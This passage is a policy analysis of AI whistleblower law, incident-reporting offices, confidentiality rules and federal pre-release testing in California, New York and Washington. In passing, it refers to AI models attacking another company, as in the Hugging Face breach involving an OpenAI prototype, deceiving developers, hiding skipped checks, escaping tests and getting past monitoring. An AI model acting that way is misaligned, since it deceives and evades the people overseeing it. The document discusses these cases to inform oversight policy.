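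The Labor Code chapter is a little wider than the rest of SB 53. It covers risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the 10^26 threshold. Its definition of a critical safety incident also includes tampering with or stealing model weights when this causes property loss but no injury. The chapter uses that term only to define covered employees, so the wider definition doesn't expand what they may report. It could, however, extend coverage to many information-security staff, whose job is to prevent such thefts.

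### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report the same dangers and violations anonymously. It must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

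This lets a worried engineer bypass an unhelpful manager, but it does not inform any government. LawAI also expects companies to be able to identify who made many of the anonymous reports, especially if only a small group is allowed to use the channel. SB 53 does not expressly forbid companies from trying.

An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs reasonable cause to have a retaliation claim under the new chapter. Someone who properly reports an honest hunch, loses their anonymity and faces retaliation could therefore have no claim under that chapter.

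### Remedies for retaliation

Covered employees can sue for retaliation, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's reporting duties, as the National Law Review notes. An employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

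A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins may also recover attorney's fees.

Luskin criticizes the chapter for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and for allowing agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can still use remedies from other California laws, including wrongful-discharge claims. The chapter's main weakness is in deterring retaliation. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, and the state's older whistleblower law caps penalties at $10,000 per employee for each violation. That sum is trivial for a large developer, though a damages suit could cost it far more.

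### Contractors and other staff

An early version of SB 53 protected both employees and contractors of large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law protects only covered employees. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

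The definition's omission of contractors is serious because AI companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety evaluations. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their career on that. The definition doesn't mention former employees either.

Most employees who train models or build products probably have no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects them. That law, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), lets any employee tell any government agency about a suspected violation of law. Because SB 53 gives companies new legal duties, an engineer with no safety role can now report that the company hid a reportable incident, misled the public about catastrophic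 risk or broke its own framework.

The older law does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. It also has an exception for trade secrets, which could be a problem for employees because a company may regard almost everything about an unreleased model as a trade secret. SB 53's chapter has no such exception, so covered employees are in a stronger position when they hand over test results.

### New York's general labor law

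The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections. None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* mentions them, though one preserves existing rights under other laws. The bill originally protected employees and contractors who reported AI safety risks, but legislators removed those provisions before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Summaries that say the act protects whistleblowers may be describing that early version.

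The office of Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, told MultiState that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct. The text of Section 740, as reproduced by FindLaw, supports this claim. It protects current employees, former employees and individual contractors in every industry who report anything they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths, and it expressly allows reports to Congress and federal agencies.

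Section 740's main drawback is that a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions apply when the danger is imminent and serious, when evidence is likely to be concealed, or when the supervisor already knows and will not act. The law does not require employers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

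New York therefore protects more people and more kinds of warning without any AI-specific provision. But most major AI developers are in California, and their staff there will generally have to rely on California law.

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James also urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

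### An employee who sees a jump in capability

Suppose that on 1 April 2027 a member of a California developer's biological-risk team finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, which the previous model could not do. Nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one, so the company has no incident to report. If it files quarterly, its next confidential summary is not due until 30 June.

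The evaluator could call the attorney general or CAISI that afternoon and describe the actual results. The attorney general may pass her report to the federal government, but she doesn't have to rely on that. No other channel in SB 53 could get this information to federal officials so quickly against the company's wishes.

The law may not protect an employee who knows only about a frightening test score, because the danger has to come from the developer's activities. She has a strong case if she also knows that the company stores the weights carelessly or plans to release the model without effective safeguards. If the company has secured the model and is testing safeguards, a court might find no specific and substantial danger.

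The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out cyberattacks directed by humans and probably the acceleration of AI research. An employee could report a jump in a model's ability to do either as a violation if the company had lied about it or ignored its own framework, but not simply because the government should know about it.

If an engineer on the training team saw the same pathogen result, she would probably have no protection in California, because she is not responsible for incident risk and the company has broken no law. In New York, she would have a good claim if she reasonably believed the company's conduct was dangerous and had told a supervisor first.

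The channel could also expose an incident that a company has kept quiet. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned the government. They consider it unclear whether current law would have protected that person. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have had to connect the breach to catastrophic harm, which is difficult for a theft of test answers. But if OpenAI had not used containment measures promised in its framework, any employee could have reported that.

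Even a protected warning may achieve little, because federal officials who learn about a model might not be able to do anything about it. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has not broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Use of the channel and reasons for silence

No employee's use of the new protections appears to have become public by early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the disclosures he has reviewed from covered employees. The report need not count warnings that employees sent only to federal authorities, raised only inside their companies, or made under the older law, so a low number would be weak evidence that employees had few concerns.

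Employees have reason to hesitate before raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the firing may deter colleagues from speaking up either way. SB 53's danger clause would have helped her only if the product threatened catastrophic harm.

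In the best-documented case of contractual pressure, in 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

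SB 53 would solve only part of Kokotajlo's problem. A developer can no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general or a federal authority. But Kokotajlo wanted to be able to warn the public, and SB 53 does not protect public statements.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill covers current and former employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a superior.

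The bill protects reports of violations of federal law and of any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, so an employee could warn about poorly guarded weights before any theft.

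Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days. If they won, they would get their jobs back and twice their lost pay. Companies could not make them waive these rights or force them into arbitration first.

| Who tells a federal agency what | California law | New York law | Federal bill |
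|---|---|---|---|
| A risk evaluator reports a dangerous capability and poor safeguards, with no violation | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected |
| A training engineer reports the same | Probably not protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected |
| A contract tester reports the same | Probably not protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected |
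| An engineer reports that the company hid an incident from the state | Protected | Protected, usually after telling a supervisor | Protected if the company also mishandled a substantial danger or broke federal law |

The bill would still not protect every report of a capability jump. If a company discovered a dangerous ability and handled it well, an employee who told the government might have no claim, because the company had not failed to respond. The bill also would not create an agency to act on what employees report. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) describes such an agency as being as important as the protections.

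The Senate referred the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no later action. Twenty-two outside groups have urged the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions.

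In October, three House members introduced a separate bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

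## The state offices that receive reports and the secrecy rules they follow

The value of a developer's incident report or internal-use summary depends on who reads it and what they can do about it. California chose its emergency agency, which already ran a cybersecurity center, to receive these filings. New York created an office for them, which made its first full-time hire about three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect.

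### California's emergency agency

Cal OES is a large agency that mostly prepares for and responds to disasters. According to California's Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026), the governor's budget for 2026-27 proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the agency, with most of the money going to special programs and grants. Those totals don't show how many people handle AI reports.

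Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a secure portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can report incidents. The center is a joint effort of Cal OES, the Department of Technology, the state's military department and the Highway Patrol, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities*. By statute, it also works closely with the US Department of Homeland Security, according to the text on FindLaw.

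A cybersecurity center is a sensible place to send a report about stolen model weights or a model that has broken into another company. Its staff are less likely to know whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work, or whether a falsified log shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Cal OES has some expertise in AI policy, since it has hired someone who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53. But at the August hearing, seven months after the law took effect, its deputy director said the office was still evaluating the reporting thresholds.

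Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer files, and may review those from the public. SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, sets no deadline for the review and does not specify what should happen afterward. The law does not expressly require anyone to review the internal-use summaries, though officials will presumably read them.

Because members of the public can file reports, a company attacked by a rogue model could alert the state without waiting for the developer to admit responsibility. Hugging Face could have tried this in July, although it did not yet know whose model had attacked it and Cal OES would have been free to ignore the report.

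SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand documents, question staff or inspect a model when a report is vague. The law authorizes Cal OES to adopt regulations only to designate a federal standard as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, so the office cannot use SB 53 to write more detailed reporting rules.

### The attorney general and the Department of Technology

California's attorney general receives whistleblowers' reports and enforces SB 53. Developers do not send him their incident reports or summaries, so he partly depends on Cal OES to notice a problem and tell him.

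Cal OES may pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which should include the attorney general's office. The clause does not mention internal-use summaries, so false ones could be hard to catch. Suppose a developer tells Cal OES in a summary that a model poses little risk, while an employee gives the attorney general test results that suggest the opposite. Someone has to compare the two documents to see the contradiction. The attorney general could subpoena the summary from the company, but he would first need a reason to ask for it.

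Under New York's RAISE Act, the office in the Department of Financial Services may send incident reports and summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state attorney general.

California's Department of Technology has a separate job, which an analysis from the California Legislature describes as offering guidance on "refining the scope over time". In its yearly review of who the law covers, it has to take several things into account:

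- thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or releasing a model that the law will cover it;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

These aims conflict. A threshold of 10^26 operations is simple, and a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed it. But outsiders often cannot check how many operations a run used, and that number is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would fit the law's purpose better, but a developer might not know whether its model met the definition until training had finished.

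The department must also follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes.

### New York's new office

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 to enforce several AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT is the DFS office that will administer the RAISE Act.

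The New York office's first full-time hire was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, whom Hochul introduced on 21 September. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and who teaches compliance at Fordham Law. That is a good background for setting up a filing system, but the office will have to hire or borrow people with the skills to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly.

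New York's DFS office opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce AI law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Developers' reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027, even if the office has adopted no rules by then.

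New York may also be able to get help from outside researchers. In November, Hochul established a center to study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Chip Dispatch reports that the center is at SUNY Binghamton, a state university, and has $55 million in funding.

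Placing the office inside a financial regulator may help states share confidential AI reports. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange these reports securely through a platform that already exists for financial regulation.

### Registration and funding

Under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, or did in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50 percent, so it will often have no owners to list.

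A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information materially changes. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California keeps no such list under SB 53, so New York's should give outsiders their first official record of which companies consider themselves large frontier developers.

The law also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". A broad reading would let the office ask each company to name its most capable model, including one it uses only internally. A more capable model might then count as a material change and require a new statement. A developer could object that the law's list covers only owners, addresses and contacts, and a court might well agree.

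The registered developers pay for the office. The Department of Financial Services divides the full cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares", though the law does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, number of models or something else. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million. That is at most 0.4 percent of a large developer's revenue, so New York could afford well-paid technical staff without taking money from other public services. SB 53 provides no equivalent funding for Cal OES.

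### The power to add reporting duties

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law gives the office authority to adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. The office may also "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The law's examples include information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office, but the list is open-ended.

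The most important difference between the two state offices is that the DFS office could fill some of the gaps in New York's law by regulation, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to fill most of its gaps. The DFS office could, for example, specify what an internal-use summary must contain or require developers to answer follow-up questions by a deadline.

It might even require a developer to report promptly when a model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own framework, which neither legislature required. That would be the boldest use of the power and the easiest to challenge. A developer could argue that permission to "consider" new requirements is not permission to impose them, and that the legislature had already decided which events are reportable. The first argument seems weak, since an agency would have little reason to consider rules it could never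 adopt, but the second is more serious. A rule about follow-up information would be safer because the law specifically mentions such information.

### Who may see the reports

Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so journalists and researchers have no right to see them. California also exempts covered employees' reports. The exemptions do not stop a developer from publishing its own report. They have no time limit, so a report of a flaw that a company fixed in 2027 could still be secret in 2037.

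New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers summaries that developers submit under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. California's law puts the same duty in its section on frameworks and transparency reports, which corresponds to New York's section 1421. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's rewrite aligned the act with California's law. The drafters may have moved the duty and kept the old cross-reference. Someone requesting a summary could argue that the exemption does not apply, but a court would probably disagree, because section 1421 requires no such summaries and, under another provision of the act, developers submit them "confidentially". The legislature could prevent this dispute by correcting the section number.

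The states also differ on who in government can see the reports. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" so that only staff with a "specific need to know" can see reports related to internal use. New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and limits access to "personnel authorized to know the information". The DFS office can presumably decide whom to authorize, so it has more freedom to involve specialists.

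These limits may apply to some incident reports as well as the summaries. Developers must state whether an incident was associated with internal use, and if they state that it was, the report is arguably "related to internal use".

California's stricter wording lowers the risk of leaks but could make a small team's work harder. If nobody at the cybersecurity center understands a biological risk assessment, Cal OES would naturally want to show it to a university virologist. But the virologist may not count as "personnel", and would have a need to know only because Cal OES needs help. Cal OES could solve this by hiring a few outside experts as part-time staff. New York would have a milder version of this problem if it wanted help from the researchers in Binghamton.

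### Yearly reports based on very few cases

Every year from January 2027, Cal OES must produce a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The DFS office must do the same from January 2028, and may recommend changes to the law. Both offices send their reports to the governor and legislators, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

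Aggregation works well when there are thousands of cases, but here there may be two or none. If California reported that developers disclosed two incidents in 2027, a reader could not tell whether they were near-disasters or borderline cases of a model hiding a skipped check. Adding the month and the kind of incident would help, but so few companies train frontier models that these details might identify the developer.

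A report of zero incidents would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to notice, that they read the definition narrowly or that they broke the law. California's first report could easily show zero, since Cal OES thinks even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold.

The reports will also be slow. An incident that a developer reports in February 2027 might not appear in California's figures until January 2028. A backlog could delay it by another year, because the reports cover incidents the office has "reviewed".

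Cal OES could make its report more useful without naming anyone. It could give the number of reports it received, including those it judged not to qualify, and how many came from the public. It could also explain how it interprets unclear terms such as "loss of control", using invented examples. That would probably help developers and legislators more than a count of incidents.

### Penalties

In both states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, which increase with the severity of the violation. Both laws penalize companies for the same four violations: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and breaking their own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later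 one.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that hides a critical safety incident therefore breaks the law in both states but faces no fine under either penalty clause. California's attorney general might still sue it under the Unfair Competition Law.

The only penalty New York's DFS office can impose itself is a fine of $1,000, after a hearing, for each day that a large developer fails to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. Chip Dispatch links registration to fines of up to $1 million and $3 million, but those are the attorney general's penalties. She could perhaps seek them in addition to the DFS fine by arguing that a missing statement is a required document that the company failed to transmit.

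The table shows the maximum penalties in four cases, assuming that each missed filing counts as a separate violation.

| Violation | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer hides one incident (first violation) | $1 million | $1 million |
| A large developer misses four quarterly summaries | $4 million | $10 million |
| A large developer does not register for a year | No such duty | $365,000 from the DFS office, perhaps more in court |
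| A smaller frontier developer hides an incident | No specific penalty | No specific penalty |

Even a $10 million fine is only 2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that could owe it. A developer might decide that the fine is cheaper than losing a major customer or delaying a release because of an honest report, especially if it thinks nobody will find out. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation are probably stronger deterrents, but both depend on someone discovering the violation, which is hard for outsiders when filings are confidential.

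### Whether secrecy is worth its cost

California's constitution requires the legislature to justify limits on public access to official records, so legislators wrote in SB 53 that disclosing the reports could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is clearly true of some reports. For example, a useful account of how a model got past its developer's monitoring could help someone else do the same before the developer has fixed the weakness.

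Secrecy may also make companies more candid, because a developer that expects competitors, reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers to read its summary will probably keep it short and reassuring. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show how much a company may hold back from the public.

But confidentiality protects a company only from the public. Neither law promises leniency to a developer that reports its own mistake, and in New York the office can give the report directly to the attorney general. A cautious lawyer would still advise a company to write as little as possible. Neither law sets a minimum for the summaries, so the company could follow that advice, and the states have given up public scrutiny without ensuring that the reports are candid.

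The secrecy rules considerably limit outside scrutiny. Nobody outside government can check a confidential summary the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's published documents, or check the state offices' own work on confidential reports. People could dispute Cal OES's judgment about the Hugging Face breach only because both companies had made the facts public.

The case for secrecy is strongest during an incident or before a model is released, and it weakens with time. Legislators could keep both kinds of report confidential at first, then require the state to publish a redacted version after, say, a year, unless the office explained in writing why the danger remained. Developers would then write their reports knowing that experts might eventually read them.

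## How state reports reach Washington, and what federal agencies collect themselves

California and New York both allow, but do not require, their officials to send developers' reports to the federal government. Federal agencies also learn about new models directly from developers, through tests before release and private conversations, both of which are voluntary. In 2026, federal officials received a serious warning this way that neither state's law would have required.

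### The power to pass reports on

SB 53 allows Cal OES or the attorney general to send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or "the federal government", but doesn't specify a federal agency. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act allows the state's DFS office to send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". That phrase is broad enough to include federal agencies, though the clause doesn't mention them.

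Neither law sets a deadline for forwarding reports to federal agencies. If a developer reports an incident to Cal OES on the last permitted day, 15 days after discovering it, and officials take three weeks to review the report, the FBI could learn of the incident 36 days after its discovery without anyone breaking the law. Cal OES could also decide not to tell the FBI at all.

The two states weigh the decision to send a report differently. California's officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security when they transmit one. The legislature probably had the risks of sending in mind, so a cautious official could treat the list as four reasons to wait. But national security can also be a reason to send a report. If someone has stolen a model's weights and used them to hurt people, keeping the report from the FBI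 is probably more dangerous than sending it.

New York's list starts with reasons to share a report: how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues, what other laws require and whether agencies need to coordinate. The DFS office may also consider the four risks on California's list but doesn't have to. Forwarding a report the same day is therefore easier for an official to justify in New York than in California.

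Existing relationships may matter more than the wording. Cal OES's cybersecurity center already works closely with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), so its staff should know whom to call about a cyberattack. They are less likely to have a regular contact at CAISI, although CAISI would often understand the report better.

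Neither law requires the state to sign a sharing agreement with CAISI, CISA or the FBI, or to publish one if it does. A useful agreement would specify a contact on each side, a deadline for forwarding urgent reports and who may read them. Under New York's law, federal officials can send questions to the contacts that each large developer registers, who are responsible for receiving inquiries from "other governmental entities" as well as from the DFS office. The law does not expressly require these contacts to answer.

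### Internal-use summaries held in California

Because California's sharing clause omits internal-use summaries, a court could infer that the legislature meant to keep them from federal officials. SB 53's need-to-know rule for these summaries also seems to refer to the state's own staff.

Other California law fills only part of this gap. The state's Public Records Act lets an agency share an exempt record with another governmental agency that agrees to keep it confidential, without losing the right to withhold it from the public. Because that rule presupposes that agencies share such records, it would help Cal OES defend sending a summary to CAISI. But it does not override the stricter limit in SB 53, so a careful state lawyer might well advise against sending one.

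Federal officials can get the same document in other ways. They can ask the developer, which is free to share its own summary with anyone. A congressional committee or a federal grand jury could also subpoena it. From January 2027, a developer subject to both laws will probably send much the same summary to New York, whose DFS office has clear permission to forward it. These routes work only if a federal official knows there is something worth asking for, or a New York official recognizes something worth forwarding. California's legislature could fix the problem by adding the summaries to the sharing clause.

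### Federal freedom-of-information law

The states' public-records exemptions do not bind federal agencies. Under New York's law, any report the DFS office sends to another governmental entity stays exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. That exemption protects a copy held by another New York agency, but not one held by CISA.

Once a federal agency holds a copy, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The act has its own exemptions, including ones for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, classified information, and some law enforcement records. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information counts as confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Most internal-use summaries should meet that test, especially if the agency promises confidentiality in writing before it receives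 them.

An incident report is a little harder to protect from disclosure, because a plain statement that a model injured someone may contain no commercial secret. But the exemptions would usually cover the parts that could help an attacker or a competitor, so the risk of disclosure is a weak reason for a state to withhold a serious report from federal officials.

The act also does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could ask CISA for a report that journalists cannot get.

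### CAISI's tests and the June 2026 order

CAISI first got access to unreleased models when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would let it examine major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. With early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, CAISI's staff could test the model's hacking ability themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's account.

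President Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

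The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered;
- it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- it can work with the government to choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

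The 30 days are a maximum. If a developer planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 May 2027, federal testers might get it on 1 April or on 30 April. The clause also assumes a planned release, so it does not fit a model that a company intends to keep to itself, such as the OpenAI research prototype that took part in the Hugging Face breach. The developer could still ask whether such a model was covered.

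The test for covered models concerns only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was no better at hacking than its predecessor would not become a covered frontier model. CAISI might still find the danger under its own agreements, since its remit includes biology.

A separate part of the order created a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure cooperate to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Companies can use it to warn the government about flaws that their models discover. The order does not call on them to report a model that deceives its developer or escapes from a test.

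The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order does not mention a national "reporting and disclosure standard", though the administration had planned six months earlier to explore one (DWT, 2026). The firm also asks whether officials will use early access to impose "soft mandates" on developers. The order prohibits using its frontier model provisions to create a mandatory license or approval before release.

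### The August framework and the September accord

Agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House kept it private. It still had not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

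*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the voluntary US framework tests models' hacking abilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, Constantin reported, but the White House would not disclose who had seen the final version or when companies would start using it. Reviewing a draft does not commit a company to following it.

The framework probably covers tests before release but not incidents, because the order that created it called only for tests and access. Outsiders cannot confirm this while the text is private. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmarks, since a developer that knew the tests could train a model to do well or badly on them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the basic terms, such as which companies take part and whether they promise to report failures.

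The White House did publish a later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a four-point plan centered on independent audits and internal controls.

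Days later, Trump chose the director of national intelligence to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

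None of these five commitments involves reporting to the government. The auditors might find problems that federal officials ought to know about, but Stan points out that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

### The cryptography warning

The most important federal warning that has become public came outside the scheduled reports. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that while testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. Because these weaknesses lie in the mathematics behind the methods, they predate the models. The companies wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

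Both companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Federal officials knew well before the public did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that private talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reportedly told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

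The government used the information. On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies said publicly that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The NSA also published guidance on switching to post-quantum cryptography. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

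Companies publish some of this work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published those results in detail, but it and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind the later findings.

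### Why neither state law required the report

The cryptographic findings were not a critical safety incident. There is no public sign that anyone stole model weights, that a person was hurt or that a model deceived its developer. Researchers asked their models to do mathematics, and the models did it unusually well. SB 53 therefore did not require a report to California, and the RAISE Act would not have required one to New York if it had been in force.

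The internal-use summaries are more relevant, but they probably still don't cover the fear VandeHei describes among intelligence officials, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Human spies would direct that attack, so it falls outside the laws' definition of catastrophic risk even if the losses ran to many billions of dollars.

A developer might also have assessed whether its model could exploit the weaknesses on its own. That assessment could belong in a summary to Cal OES if testing counts as internal use. Cal OES would then have received perhaps a paragraph at the end of the quarter and would have had no clear permission to forward it to the NSA.

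A transparency report would have helped even less, because the companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models and could later have redacted them.

A state office may be the wrong place for such a secret. Few state employees could judge a new attack on a cipher, and every extra copy gives foreign intelligence services another target. The better criticism of the state laws is that they would not have required the companies to tell anyone. A legislature could require a developer to notify a suitable federal agency of such a discovery and tell the state only that it had done so.

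### Voluntary access and mandatory reporting compared

| | State reporting | Federal access |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every frontier developer for incidents, large ones for summaries | Developers that choose to |
| What it covers | Four kinds of incident, and catastrophic risk from internal use | Mainly hacking ability, plus whatever a company volunteers |
| Detail | A few sentences may be enough | Testers can use the model itself |
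| Timing | 15 days or 72 hours for incidents, normally quarterly for summaries | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, or earlier by choice |
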